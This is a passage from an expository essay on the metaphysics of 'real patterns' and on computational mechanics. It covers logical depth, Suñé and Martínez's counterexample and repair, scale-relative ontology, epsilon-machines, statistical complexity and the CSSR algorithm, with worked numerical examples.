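Only the Life grid is deep. The physicist Charles Bennett, who proposed the measure, wanted complexity to increase as a system organises itself. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he notes that free energy is unsuitable because a vat of nitroglycerine has more of it than a human body. The ability to perform any computation is also unsuitable, because it doesn't distinguish a system that could do something complex from one in which something complex has happened. For example, the rule of Life allows universal computation even when the grid is empty.

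John Collier, who co-wrote the book's main chapter on real patterns with Ladyman and Ross, had argued for logical depth as a measure of physical complexity. Suñé and Martínez consider logical depth an idiosyncratic choice, since most of the literature on real patterns uses program length.

### Possible devices and possible perspectives

Dennett counts a pattern as real whether or not anyone can find its short description. Ladyman and Ross are stricter and require a pattern to be projectible "from a perspective that physics tells us could be physically occupied" (quoted in McAllister). Nobody has to occupy that perspective, so the weather had real patterns before people existed.

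Ladyman explains that the definition refers to perspectives because scientific theories are tools for agents inside the universe. These agents need channels to get information about a system and internal states to compute with. They can't fully describe themselves in their models. A description of the whole universe at every scale is therefore irrelevant to any theory that scientists could develop and test.

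The restriction to physically possible devices also keeps higher-level patterns from counting as redundant. Suppose the universe is deterministic and its laws and initial state would fit on a few pages. If the definition allowed an unlimited computer, species and markets would be redundant, because that computer could calculate everything from those pages. But no device inside the universe could simulate all of it in detail, so by Ladyman and Ross's definition the pages don't make anything else redundant.

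McAllister objects that a test of which patterns correspond to structures in the world can't rely on current physics' account of what the world contains. This is a problem for anyone who wants a test independent of science, but Ladyman and Ross want a metaphysics based on science. Here they need physics only to limit which observations and computations are possible. Their view implies, however, that a discovery about the limits of computation could change the list of what exists.

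### What exists depends on the scale

Rainforest realism is the view that the objects of the special sciences, such as viruses and markets, are as real as those of physics. Ladyman states it as "to be is to be a real pattern". This replaces Quine's criterion that what exists is whatever our best overall theory quantifies over. Ladyman argues that scientists have no such single theory. An engineer can treat an iron bar as continuous matter, while a physicist treats it as a lattice of separate atoms, and these descriptions don't combine into one list of objects.

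Ladyman and Ross conclude that ontology, the inventory of what exists, is relative to scale. Under Boyle's law, for example, the pressure of a gas at a fixed temperature is inversely proportional to its volume, so halving the volume doubles the pressure. Real gases obey the law only approximately, and only if the volume changes slowly. A few molecules in a vast container don't obey it at all, because together they don't behave like a gas, although the molecules still exist and follow their own laws.

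The number of molecules matters because pressure is an average. In a region averaging 10²² molecules, random movement changes the number by about one part in 10¹¹. If the average is 100, typical changes are about 10%, and there is no steady density for a law to describe. Pressure is also an average over time, since over a short enough interval a piston receives only separate impacts. "Scale" can therefore refer to length, time, the number of parts or the number of interactions. The emptiest vacuum made on Earth is denser than the gases astrophysicists study, so whether a region contains a gas depends on the scale at which it is considered.

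This doesn't make existence a matter of choice. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell called a body a material particle if the distances between its parts don't matter for the investigation, so even a planet can be a particle. As Ladyman notes, Maxwell refers to the investigator's purposes, but the world determines which descriptions work. An astronomer can treat Mars as a point when calculating its orbit, but nobody can use classical mechanics to describe how electrons behave, whatever their purpose.

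### A pattern padded with noise

Suñé and Martínez show that the 2007 definition doesn't enforce the principle behind it. In one example, A1, A2 and A3 are random strings of 200 MB each. Joining them gives A, and writing A twice gives the data set D. Adding 200 MB of unrelated random digits to A1 gives another candidate pattern.

```
A         A1 A2 A3              600 MB
D         A1 A2 A3 A1 A2 A3   1,200 MB
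padded    A1 noise              400 MB
```

The padded string is redundant, since A1 contains everything useful in it. To test whether the definition excludes it, Suñé and Martínez restate the definition in terms of program length. K(D) is the length of the shortest program that outputs D, here about 600 MB, because the program has to contain A once and copy it. K(D|P) is the length of the shortest program that outputs D when it can also read the string P. The difference, K(D) − K(D|P), is the information that P carries about D. In their version, P is a real pattern if, for some D, this difference is positive and no string Q has both K(Q) < K(P) and K(D|Q) = 0, ignoring small constants.

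| Candidate | Its own complexity | Program still needed to output D | Information about D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 MB | almost nothing | 600 MB |
| A1 | 200 MB | 400 MB | 200 MB |
| padded | 400 MB | 400 MB | 200 MB |

The padded string carries 200 MB of information about D, so it could fail to count as real only by being redundant. It would be redundant only if some string with a complexity of less than 400 MB could produce all of D, which is impossible because producing D takes 600 MB of information. The padded string therefore counts as real, and so does A1 with any other amount of noise, as long as the total stays under 600 MB.

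The definition fails because it sets a stricter requirement for rivals than for candidates. A candidate only has to carry some information about the data, while a rival has to produce all the data. Real measurements usually contain a lot of noise, so often only an almost complete record could produce them exactly, and the redundancy condition then excludes almost nothing.

McAllister makes the opposite complaint, that the condition allows at most one real pattern in any data set, because a more economical encoding always rules out less economical ones of the same data. On Suñé and Martínez's reading, though, A, A1 and the padded string all meet the condition, which would make the definition too lenient.

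### Suñé and Martínez's repair

One might simply prefer the shorter of any two candidates. But the first half of A2 is shorter than A1, and they carry information about different parts of D, so neither makes the other redundant. Suñé and Martínez therefore ask whether one candidate adds anything to another. They call a pattern Q dispensable for D if there is another pattern P such that

K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q).

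Q is dispensable if someone who already has P gains nothing from Q, and P is simpler. A pattern is real if, for at least one data set, it carries information about the data and is not dispensable. The padded string fails this test for D. With A1 alone, a program for D needs another 400 MB, and adding the padded string doesn't reduce this. A1 is also simpler, at 200 MB compared with 400 MB for the padded string.

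The repair excludes the padding but doesn't fully enforce the non-redundancy principle. A contains everything in A1, so someone who has A doesn't need A1 to reconstruct D. Yet A1 still counts as real, because A is more complex than A1. Suñé and Martínez welcome this result, since researchers who had found A1 but not yet A2 or A3 would have learned something valuable about D. That seems reasonable, but it means that a pattern can be real without being required for a full description.

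The repaired definition counts A1 as real, but it also counts some very artificial strings as real. One example is the string made by comparing A1 with A2 digit by digit, writing 0 wherever they agree and 1 wherever they differ. This string is 200 MB long, looks random and appears nowhere in D. But it carries 200 MB of information about D, since anyone who has it can work out A2 from A1, and no simpler string carries the same information.

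### Does it matter that they replaced logical depth?

Suñé and Martínez say that a reader who prefers logical depth can substitute it throughout their argument. This works for the counterexample. Any string that is enough to produce D must be at least 600 MB (4.8 billion bits) long, so it takes at least 4.8 billion steps to write out. The padded string takes about 3.2 billion steps. No string with a lower logical depth than the padded string can therefore produce D, so the padded string still passes.

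Program length also makes the comparison with the bit map easier to understand. A program that prints a bit map takes about one step per bit, and no program can output the data in fewer steps. If the comparison were about speed, no compressed description would beat the bit map.

Under the repaired definition, however, the choice of measure can change whether a description is dispensable. For example, a record might show which cells are lit at every 1,001st tick on a grid that contains a single glider. One description of the record consists of the cell rule and the starting shape. The rule takes 18 bits, one for each of the nine possible numbers of lit neighbours for a lit cell, and another nine for an unlit cell. The shape takes nine more. A description in terms of gliders takes 36 bits for the four shapes in the cycle, plus a few for the motion. Both descriptions also need the starting position.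 On this crude count, the cell description is simpler, and it determines the entire record, so the glider description is dispensable.

But predicting the record from the cell rule takes far more steps, which affects running time but not program length. If the test uses relative logical depth instead of conditional complexity, the glider description can pass because it makes the calculation faster. Saving effort was one of Dennett's main reasons for taking gliders seriously, so Ladyman and Ross had a better reason to care about running time than Suñé and Martínez suggest.

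Suñé and Martínez also admit that anyone can make any random string real by writing it twice and calling the result a data set. They conclude that definitions like theirs and Ladyman and Ross's are interesting only for data from empirical research. They don't give a general account of which data sets qualify. This is a large gap, because a single suitable data set is enough to make a pattern real.

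### When the details stop mattering

One philosophical example of an artificial combination is the trout-turkey, which consists of a particular trout and a particular turkey, wherever the two animals are. In *Emerging into the Rainforest*, Franklin and Robertson (2024) want a test that admits viruses and excludes trout-turkeys, and they base it on dependencies, such as laws and causal relations, instead of data compression. On their test, a higher-level entity counts as real if it takes part in novel dependencies that screen off lower-level details.

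Screening off means that the details matter until one knows the higher-level facts. Whether the water in a kettle boils depends on how its molecules are moving. Once someone knows that the temperature is 100°C, further facts about individual molecules make almost no difference to the prediction. In terms of probabilities, for a state of the molecules that makes boiling more likely,

P(boils | molecules) > P(boils), but P(boils | temperature, molecules) ≈ P(boils | temperature).

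The second relation is only approximate because some micro-states can be exceptions, such as one in which a piece of debris is about to destroy a glider. Franklin and Robertson accept such exceptions if they are rare or if scientists can specify them. Total cholesterol doesn't satisfy the relation even approximately as a cause of heart disease, because high-density and low-density cholesterol affect the risk differently.

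The novelty condition prevents double counting. When two stars orbit each other near a black hole, an astronomer can predict the pair's path from their shared centre of mass, without following either star. But Franklin and Robertson don't count the pair as something additional, because it obeys the same law of gravitation as each star. A gas is different because the equation that describes its approach to equilibrium has a direction in time, unlike the equations for its molecules.

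The tobacco mosaic virus passes both tests. It consists of a strand of RNA inside a helix of 2,130 identical protein units, and it makes tobacco leaves mottle. Someone who knows that a plant has the active virus can predict the mottling without knowing the molecular details. None of the proteins can cause mottling alone, and neither can the same parts in the wrong arrangement. Franklin and Robertson think biologists can probably explain all this from the bottom up, but they don't think such an explanation makes viruses any less real.

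A trout-turkey fails because the only way to predict its future position is to find out what the trout and the turkey each do, then combine the results. Dennett's lost socks fail for the same reason.

The pollster who counts only people with vowel surnames is a harder case. Suppose each week everyone copies the previous week's answer of a random member of the hundred. If 60 people said yes, the expected total next week is also 60, whoever the 60 were. If 10 of those 60 were among the 30 people with vowel surnames, the expected number of yeses in that group next week is 18, which is 60% of 30 and can't be worked out from the 10 alone. So the total screens off the individual answers, unlike the vowel count.

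Now suppose people ignore each other and repeat their own answers nine times in ten. The vowel count then predicts its own future as well as the full list of answers does, so it screens off the details just as the total does. The novelty condition might exclude the vowel count because it only adds up the answers of independent people, but then it would exclude the total too. Franklin and Robertson's test can separate useful groupings from arbitrary ones when the parts interact, but it is much less able to do so when they don't. Franklin and Robertson set aside the general question of what makes one variable better than another.

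Franklin and Robertson think their account generalises Ladyman and Ross's. In their view, compression works because a description can leave out details that have been screened off, so they consider the language of information theory useful but optional. They also don't need Ladyman and Ross's claim that patterns are more basic than the things that take part in them.

In *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, Andersen (2024) thinks critics who invent perverse examples misunderstand what a definition of a pattern is for. On her pragmatist view, the definition alone shouldn't decide which examples to accept. This is a good defence of a permissive definition of "pattern", which would allow the string that compares A1 with A2. Ladyman and Ross can't use this defence so easily, because they want their definition of a real pattern to settle what exists.

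### Independent measurements

In his 2024 restatement, Ladyman puts more weight on a requirement missing from the 2007 definition. Scientists usually accept an object only when several independent kinds of measurement point to it. Many physicists and chemists already believed in atoms when Jean Perrin determined the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, but the agreement between results from completely different processes convinced holdouts such as Henri Poincaré. Geologists first proposed tectonic plates to explain large-scale geological and fossil evidence, and accepted them after finding matching magnetic patterns on the ocean floor.

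Ladyman distinguishes this point about evidence from a claim about objects, that anything real can be detected in more than one way. This claim would help with the problem that Suñé and Martínez leave open. If someone writes a random string twice, the string is a pattern in that data set, but no other measurement will detect it. The claim isn't a complete solution, because one still has to decide when two measurements are independent. It also can't mean that an object becomes real when the second measurement is made, because the plates were moving long before anyone studied the ocean floor.

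Gliders fail this requirement because they appear only in the cells. Ladyman thinks the Game of Life misleads philosophers for this reason, because it has a privileged bottom level, and because its cells don't really interact. The mechanism that changes the cells is in the computer running the game, and the gliders would be the same whichever computer ran it. Living things, by contrast, depend on particular physical and chemical mechanisms to stay alive.

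The game is also a misleading example of compression, because most scientific compression is lossy, so the original details can't be recovered from it. The ideal gas law, for example, uses three variables to describe a system with about 10²³ degrees of freedom. A principle that admits only the patterns required for lossless reconstruction therefore fits most of science poorly.

Ladyman now describes a real pattern as something indispensable to projectible generalisations that predict and explain how the world behaves. On this description, temperature is real because physicists can't state their laws of heat without it, whether or not it helps anyone list the molecules. The change removes the problem with lossless reconstruction but loses much of the precision of the 2007 definition, because Ladyman offers no formal test of when a generalisation could do without one of its variables.

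## What is an epsilon-machine, and how is one found?

Computational mechanics has an exact rule for what a description may leave out, though only for predicting a sequence of observations from its past. The rule is to ignore any difference between two pasts that doesn't change the probabilities of what comes next. An epsilon-machine is the description an observer gets by applying this rule to all possible pasts.

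The golden mean process generates a sequence of 0s and 1s. After a 0 it always produces a 1, and after a 1 it produces either symbol with equal probability, so two 0s never occur in a row. The process is named after the golden ratio (about 1.618) because each extra symbol multiplies the number of allowed strings by roughly that factor. It can produce only 144 of the 1,024 binary strings of length ten.

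An observer who has watched this process for a long time has seen one of an astronomical number of possible pasts, but only the last symbol matters. All pasts that end in 1 give the same probabilities for every possible future, and so do all pasts that end in 0. These two classes of pasts are the causal states of the process. In general, two pasts x and y belong to the same causal state if

P(future | x) = P(future | y) for every possible future.

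The condition applies to futures of any length. In the repeating sequence 001001001, for example, the next symbol is 0 after both "01" and "10". But the symbol after that is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the two pasts belong to different causal states. This sequence has three causal states, one for each position in the cycle.

The current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state. Suppose instead that two pasts were in the same state but that a further 1 took them to different states. Some continuation would then be more likely after one of the extended pasts than after the other. "1, then this continuation" would also be more likely after one of the original pasts than after the other, so they could not have been in the same state. An observer therefore needs to remember only the current state and can look up the new one after each symbol.

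An epsilon-machine consists of the causal states and the transition probabilities between them. The golden mean process has this one:

```
state A (last symbol 1):   prints 1, stays in A     probability 1/2
                           prints 0, moves to B     probability 1/2
state B (last symbol 0):   prints 1, moves to A     probability 1
```

Shalizi and Crutchfield use the word "causal" in a weak sense, meaning only that one kind of event regularly follows another with certain probabilities. An epsilon-machine built from barometer readings might predict tomorrow's readings well, but it could not be used to predict what would happen if someone pushed the needle.

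### Why no other predictor does better

Any method of predicting from the past sorts pasts into groups and makes the same prediction for every past in a group. Someone who predicts a binary sequence from its last three symbols uses eight groups. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal states predict as well as the whole past does, that no equally good grouping is smaller, and that no other grouping has both properties.

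The proof about prediction is short. Sorting pasts into groups can only discard information, so no grouping predicts better than the past itself. The causal states reach this limit because all the pasts in a causal state give the same probabilities by definition. If R is any grouping and S is the causal states, then for the next L symbols

H(next L | R) ≥ H(next L | S) = H(next L | whole past).

Suppose a rival grouping predicts as well as the causal states. None of its groups can mix pasts from two causal states, because the group's prediction would then be an average of two different sets of probabilities, and averaging them increases uncertainty. In the golden mean process, an observer who puts all pasts in one group can only say that the next symbol is 1 with probability 2/3, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. Keeping the two states apart reduces this to 0.667 bits on average. The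 rival can therefore differ from the causal states only by splitting them into smaller groups. Each smaller group determines the causal state, and a quantity determined by another can't have higher entropy than it. So the rival needs at least as much memory as the causal states.

If the rival takes exactly as much memory, the causal state must also determine the piece. The rival is then the same set of states under different labels, except perhaps for pasts with probability zero.

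These theorems concern predictions of the entire future. Someone who only needs to predict the next symbol of 001001001 can merge the two states that come before a 0, which reduces the memory from 1.58 bits to 0.92 without making the predictions less accurate. But after reading a 0, they would not know which of the two remaining states they were in without looking back at the record.

The theorems also do not cover observers who would accept worse predictions in order to use less memory. Shalizi and Crutchfield expect the best compromises to range from a machine with one state and no memory up to the epsilon-machine, but they did not know what this "prediction frontier" looks like in general. Dennett's bettor Jones accepts more errors so that he can bet faster. The theorems identify the best possible predictor, but they do not show that Jones is wrong to use a simpler one.

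### Measuring memory and chance

The statistical complexity, C, is the entropy of the causal states. It measures how much an ideal predictor has to remember, on average:

C = −Σ P(state) log₂ P(state).

The entropy rate, h, is the uncertainty about the next symbol that remains when the predictor knows the state, averaged over the states:

h = Σ P(state) × H(next symbol | state).

The excess entropy, E, is the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future of a process, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

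Feldman (1998), in *A Brief Introduction to Information Theory, Excess Entropy and Computational Mechanics*, starts with simple cases. A fair coin's past doesn't affect its future, so all pasts belong to one causal state. The coin has C = 0, h = 1 and E = 0. The alternating sequence 010101 has two causal states, and the process spends half its time in each, so C = 1 bit. The current state determines the next symbol, so h = 0. The past also determines which of two possible futures will follow, so E = 1 bit.

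The golden mean process combines memory and chance. It enters state B only from state A, and does so half the time it is in A, which makes P(B) half of P(A). Since the two probabilities add up to 1, they are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. This gives

C = (2/3) log₂(3/2) + (1/3) log₂ 3 = log₂ 3 − 2/3 ≈ 0.918 bits

h = (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 0 = 2/3 ≈ 0.667 bits per symbol

E = C − h = log₂ 3 − 4/3 ≈ 0.252 bits,

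in agreement with the values in *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009).

The last line needs an explanation because E is not always C − h. Suppose someone sees only the future and tries to work out which state the process was in. If the next symbol is 0, which happens a third of the time, the state was A. If it is 1, the state was equally likely to be A or B, and later symbols don't help because the process is now in A either way. So the future leaves one bit of uncertainty about the state two thirds of the time, or 2/3 of a bit on average. Subtracting that from the 0.918 bits the predictor has to remember leaves E, the 0.252 bits that show up in the future.

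The excess entropy can also be found by adding up how much an observer overestimates the randomness of the process at each block length. An observer who counts single symbols and ignores their order would estimate the randomness at 0.918 bits per symbol. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* shows that looking at pairs of neighbouring symbols is enough to bring this estimate down to the true value of 2/3. The single-symbol estimate is the only one that is too high, so the excess entropy is again 0.252 bits.

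Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the excess entropy, E, is never larger than C, the memory a predictor needs. The two are equal only when the future would eventually reveal the present state. Researchers had repeatedly reinvented excess entropy under names such as "stored information", but it can be much less than the memory a predictor needs, as it is for the golden mean process.

### A process that no fixed window can predict

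Suppose an observer watches the golden mean process but records only whether each symbol differs from the one before, writing 1 for a change and 0 for no change:

```
golden mean    1 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 1 1
changes          0 1 1 0 0 1 1 1 1 0
```

Every 0 in the upper row has a 1 on each side, so it produces two changes in a row. The 1s in the lower row therefore always come in runs of even length. This is the even process, and its epsilon-machine looks much like the previous one:

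```
state A (even number of 1s since the last 0):   prints 0, stays in A    probability 1/2

prints 1, moves to B    probability 1/2
state B (odd number of 1s since the last 0):    prints 1, moves to A    probability 1
```

The states again have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, so C is 0.918 bits and h is 2/3 of a bit, as before. But the excess entropy is now also 0.918 bits, because someone who sees only the future can work out the starting state by counting the 1s before the next 0. The count is even if the process started in A and odd if it started in B.

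Remembering the last symbol is enough to predict the golden mean process. No fixed number of symbols is enough for the even process, because a window full of 1s does not show where the run began. A ten-symbol window is full of 1s one time in 32, and the observer can then say only that the next symbol is 1 with probability 2/3. The observer still predicts very well, losing only 0.008 bits per symbol on average, but needs eleven groups of pasts, one for each number of 1s at the end of the window, from zero to ten. A twenty-symbol window needs 21 groups, and no window, however long, predicts quite as well as a machine with two states.

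Someone who starts watching in the middle of a run has the same problem until the first 0, which shows that the process is in state A. From then on, an observer who uses the epsilon-machine always knows the state.

### Separating structure from randomness

| Process | Causal states | C (bits) | h (bits per symbol) | E (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
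| 01 repeated | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10101100 repeated | 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Golden mean | 2 | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.252 |
| Even | 2 | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.918 |

For long sequences from sources like these, Kolmogorov complexity per symbol is about equal to the entropy rate, as Feldman explains. Kolmogorov complexity therefore ranks the coin highest and barely distinguishes a cycle of two symbols from a cycle of eight. Statistical complexity is zero for both the coin and the constant sequence, and is three times as high for the longer cycle as for the shorter one. The measures differ because a program has to reproduce every toss of the coin, while an epsilon-machine only has to reproduce the probabilities.

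This helps with a problem in Dennett's account, which is that the length of a description no longer shows how much pattern there is once the description can allow for noise. Suppose one of Dennett's rows continued forever, with each dot having the same chance of being flipped. The past would then reveal the current position in the cycle of ten black and ten white dots. The row would have 20 equally likely causal states and a statistical complexity of log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, at both the 1% noise of frame D and the 33% noise of frame E. Only the entropy rate would differ, at 0.08 bits per dot for frame D and 0.91 for frame E. At the 50% noise of frame F, every past gives even odds of black or white, so the epsilon-machine has a single state and no trace of the bars.

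At 49% noise the statistical complexity would still be 4.3 bits, although knowing the position in the cycle would reduce the uncertainty about each dot by only 0.0003 bits. An observer would need tens of thousands of dots to notice the bars. So C measures how much there is to remember, not how much remembering it improves prediction. Shalizi and Crutchfield measure that improvement separately, as the strength of a pattern. In all these examples, the strength of the causal states is how much knowing the current state reduces uncertainty about the next symbol, compared with knowing only how common each symbol is. They prove that this reduction cannot be larger than C.

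Shalizi and Crutchfield's definition of a pattern also excludes some data that pass Dennett's test. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, a long record of its tosses can be described in far fewer bits than the bit map uses. But each toss is independent of the others, so there is only one causal state and, by their definition, no pattern. Dennett's test counts any regularity that saves bits, including a simple bias, whereas their definition requires dependence between observations.

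Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) point out in *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* that statistical complexity, C, also differs from the length of a description. Dennett and Kolmogorov would count the bits needed to state a pattern, whereas C counts only the average number of bits needed to keep one's place in it. For example, a source might print only 0s, except that about once in a billion steps it prints the same passage of a million random-looking digits. Its epsilon-machine needs a separate state for each place in the passage, so writing the machine down would take about a million bits. But the source is in the passage only a thousandth of the time, so C is about 0.03 bits.

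### Finding the states in data

So far the probabilities have been known, but an analyst usually has only a finite record. In 2004, Shalizi and Shalizi, in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, described an algorithm called Causal-State Splitting Reconstruction, or CSSR, that estimates an epsilon-machine from such a record. It has three stages:

1. Put all histories in one state, as if the symbols were independent of each other.
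2. Lengthen the histories by one symbol at a time, further into the past, up to a chosen maximum. For each longer history, use a statistical test to check whether the next symbol has different frequencies than in the state of the shorter history. If it does, move the longer history to an existing state that matches, or create a new state if none does.
3. Remove the states that the process leaves and never returns to. Then split any state in which the same symbol takes different histories to different states, and repeat until the next symbol always fixes the next state.

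The tests in the second stage compare only the next symbol, although pasts in the same causal state must give the same probabilities for the whole future. The third stage makes up for this by splitting states until the current state and the next symbol always determine the new state. An observer who can predict the next symbol correctly can then predict the one after it in the same way, and so on. In the sequence 001001001, the second stage puts "01" and "10" together because a 0 follows both. The third stage separates them because that 0 leads to a different state in each case.

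In *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*, Shalizi, Shalizi and Crutchfield run CSSR on 10,000 simulated symbols from the even process. They use histories of up to three symbols and a test with a 1% risk of splitting histories that belong together.

| Most recent symbols | How often a 1 comes next | What CSSR does |
|---|---|---|
| none | 66.9% | starts with one state |
| 0 | 50.0% | creates a state |
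| 1 | 75.2% | creates a state |
| 00 and 10 | 49.5% and 50.6% | leaves them with 0 |
| 01 | 100% | creates a state |
| 11 | 67.1% | moves it to the starting state |
| 001 and 101 | 100% | leaves them with 01 |
| 011 | 50.8% | moves it to the state of 0 |
| 111 | 75.1% | moves it to the state of 1 |

This leaves four states. Two contain only the empty history or histories made up entirely of 1s, and they describe an observer who has arrived in the middle of a run. The process leaves these two states for good at the first 0, so CSSR removes them. The other two are the correct causal states. The estimated probabilities of printing a 0 or a 1 from state A are 0.497 and 0.503, and the true value of each is 0.5.

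Histories of three symbols are enough to find the states here, even though no window, however long, is enough for perfect prediction. The history "0" identifies one state and "01" identifies the other, and after that the transitions keep track of the run. Variable-length Markov models, which are standard methods for predicting from recent strings, define each state by a single string, so they would keep adding states as long as the analyst allowed longer histories.

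Shalizi and Shalizi report that the probability of CSSR assigning histories to the wrong states goes to zero as the record grows, provided that the same history gives the same probabilities at any time, there are finitely many causal states, and each state contains at least one history short enough for the algorithm to consider. Once CSSR has the right states, the typical prediction error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data.

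They also tested the algorithm against hidden Markov models, a widely used class of models with unobserved states. They fitted models with one to ten states and chose among them by performance on fresh data. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and true probabilities of ten-symbol strings, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2.

| Process | Observations | CSSR | Hidden Markov models |
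|---|---|---|---|
| Even process | 100 | 1.10 | 1.27 |
| Even process | 1,000 | 0.19 | 1.25 |
| Even process | 10,000 | 0.02 | 1.15 |
| Seven-state process | 100 | 0.70 | 1.41 |
| Seven-state process | 1,000 | 0.21 | 1.40 |
| Seven-state process | 10,000 | 0.06 | 1.40 |

In this comparison, Shalizi and Shalizi started each hidden Markov model fit with a model in which every state could lead to every other, and the fitting procedure never found the right structure from there. They acknowledge that hidden Markov models would doubtless have done well if some of the candidates had started with the right structure. The result is therefore good evidence that CSSR can discover a structure it wasn't given, but weak evidence against hidden Markov models in general.

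Earlier methods for finding epsilon-machines worked in the opposite direction, starting with a separate state for each history and merging states with similar futures. The analyst had to choose a threshold for similarity, but no single threshold suits both common and rare histories, because the measured frequencies are less accurate for rare ones. CSSR avoids this problem by using a test that accounts for the number of observations.

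### When CSSR gives the wrong answer

The most common problem is probably too little data. With four symbols and histories of length ten, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible histories, so a million observations would provide about one example of each. Even a hundred million observations, or about a hundred examples of each, would leave typical errors of up to five percentage points in the estimated probabilities.

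Structured processes need less data because they rarely or never produce most of the possible histories. About 2^(hL) histories of length L are typical, where h is the entropy rate in bits per symbol. If h is half a bit, only about 32 histories of length ten are typical. Shalizi and colleagues cite a theorem showing that estimates of string probabilities do not converge if the strings are as long as log₂ N / h or longer, where N is the number of observations. An analyst who doesn't know h can cautiously use its largest possible value, which is 2 bits for four symbols. For a million observations, the limit is then just under ten symbols.

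Sometimes identifying the states requires histories longer than this limit, and then no algorithm can recover the states from the record. With 100 symbols from the even process, CSSR never found the two correct states, and with 1,000 it found them only occasionally. Allowing longer histories than the data support produces false states, because the algorithm treats chance differences as real, and the third stage then multiplies these states. A stricter test produces fewer false states but misses small real differences.

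A poor choice of symbols can also spoil the result. The golden mean process needs a memory of one symbol if the observer records the symbols, but an unlimited memory if they record only the changes between them. CSSR can handle both, but other choices discard information that no algorithm can restore. An analyst who records temperatures only as above or below freezing will probably find little structure in a tropical climate. CSSR finds the states of the recorded symbols, which depend partly on the measuring instrument and may differ from the states of the system.

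Changing statistics are harder to handle. Suppose someone tosses a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, then switches halfway through the record to one that lands heads 70% of the time. No toss depends on any other. But in the whole record, heads follows one head 58% of the time, two heads 64% of the time and three heads 67% of the time, because a run of heads suggests that the second coin is in use. Given enough data, CSSR would keep splitting states and return a machine with a memory that neither coin has. The machine would also mispredict the next toss, which has a 70% chance of heads whatever came before. Shalizi and Crutchfield list the assumption of unchanging statistics as the most severe restriction on their theory, and any system that learns is likely to violate it.

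Finally, a very simple mechanism can have infinitely many causal states. Suppose a device has two hidden settings. In the first, it always prints 1, then stays there or moves to the second with equal probability. In the second, it either prints 1 and stays or prints 0 and returns to the first, again with equal probability. An observer who sees a 0 knows that the device is in the first setting, but becomes less sure with each 1 that follows. After a 0 followed by n 1s, the probability that the next symbol is 0 is n/(2n + 2), which gives 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on. This probability is different for every n, so each n is a separate causal state.

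No finite record is long enough to distinguish all these states. CSSR would group the longer runs of 1s together, which would make its predictions only slightly less accurate here, since the probability of a 0 is 45.5% after ten 1s and 45.8% after eleven. When the list of states is infinite, Crutchfield moves to a more powerful kind of model. In this case, a counter for the 1s since the last 0, together with the formula, replaces the list.

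The device also shows that an epsilon-machine need not resemble the mechanism behind the data. The device spends half its time in each of two settings, so its setting carries one bit, while the statistical complexity is about 2.7 bits. A predictor needs more memory than the device because the current setting is hidden and the predictor has to track the probability of each setting. The theorems show that the epsilon-machine is the smallest ideal predictor that works from past observations, but not that it is the smallest mechanism that could have produced them.

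### Newer estimators and systems with inputs

CSSR returns a single machine with no measure of confidence in it. Crutchfield (2017), in *The Origins of Computational Mechanics*, points to newer methods, including Bayesian structural inference, which starts with a list of candidate machines and uses the data to calculate a probability for each. If the record is too short to distinguish between them, several machines end up with similar probabilities, so the analyst can see that the structure is still in doubt. However, the number of candidates grows very quickly with the number of states. Replying to critics of the estimation methods of 1989 and 1990, Crutchfield argued that later work had made almost all of their concerns moot. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but the new methods still need enough data and a sensible choice of symbols.

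An epsilon-machine describes a process that runs by itself. Many systems respond to inputs, and the epsilon-transducer extends the epsilon-machine to describe them. It groups pasts, which now include both inputs and outputs, into causal states. Two pasts belong to the same state if they give the same probabilities for future outputs under every possible sequence of future inputs. The transducer consists of these states and, for each state and input, the probability of each combination of output and next state.

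A turnstile is a simple example with two causal states, locked and unlocked. Its inputs are inserting a coin and pushing the bar, and its outputs are turning and staying put. A coin unlocks it. A push then turns the bar and locks it again, but pushing a locked turnstile does nothing. The same definition applies to a software agent that answers messages, although its states would be far harder to list.

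Shalizi and Shalizi thought that CSSR could be adapted to systems with inputs. The analyst would need a record in which the inputs varied enough to reveal the states. For example, a record of people pushing a locked turnstile without paying would not show that it can open. The statistical complexity of a transducer also depends on its inputs. If people alternate between inserting a coin and pushing the bar, the turnstile spends half its time in each state and has a statistical complexity of 1 bit. If nobody pays, it stays locked and its statistical complexity is 0.

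## How much of a pattern depends on the observer?

A turnstile's statistical complexity depends on how people use it, but it can also change when an observer records different things, even if the turnstile and its users behave exactly as before. An observer has a way of measuring, a class of models, limited memory and computing power, and some tolerance for errors. Each of the three accounts allows for all four.

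| Observer's choice | Dennett | Ladyman and Ross | Computational mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | dots in a frame, or moves on a chessboard | anything observable from a physically possible position, at some scale | the symbols in the record |
| Which models to allow | cells, designs, or beliefs and desires | any model that carries information about the data | finite machines, then more powerful ones if needed |
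| Memory and computation | affects which pattern pays best | limited only by physics | counts memory but not running time |
| Tolerable errors | up to the bettor | approximate laws count, with no fixed limit | none for causal states, some for smaller machines |

Dennett, like Ladyman and Ross, tries to say what exists without referring to actual observers, so on their accounts an actual observer's speed and tolerance mostly affect which real pattern to use. Computational mechanics starts from a record, so its results always depend on the instrument that produced the record.

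### Three instruments and one cycle

Suppose a hidden device goes through four states in order, a, b, c, d, and then starts again. Three observers watch it through different instruments:

```
hidden state                     a b c d a b c d
same reading for every state     0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 for a and c, 1 for b and d     0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1
0 for a and b, 1 for c and d     0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1
```

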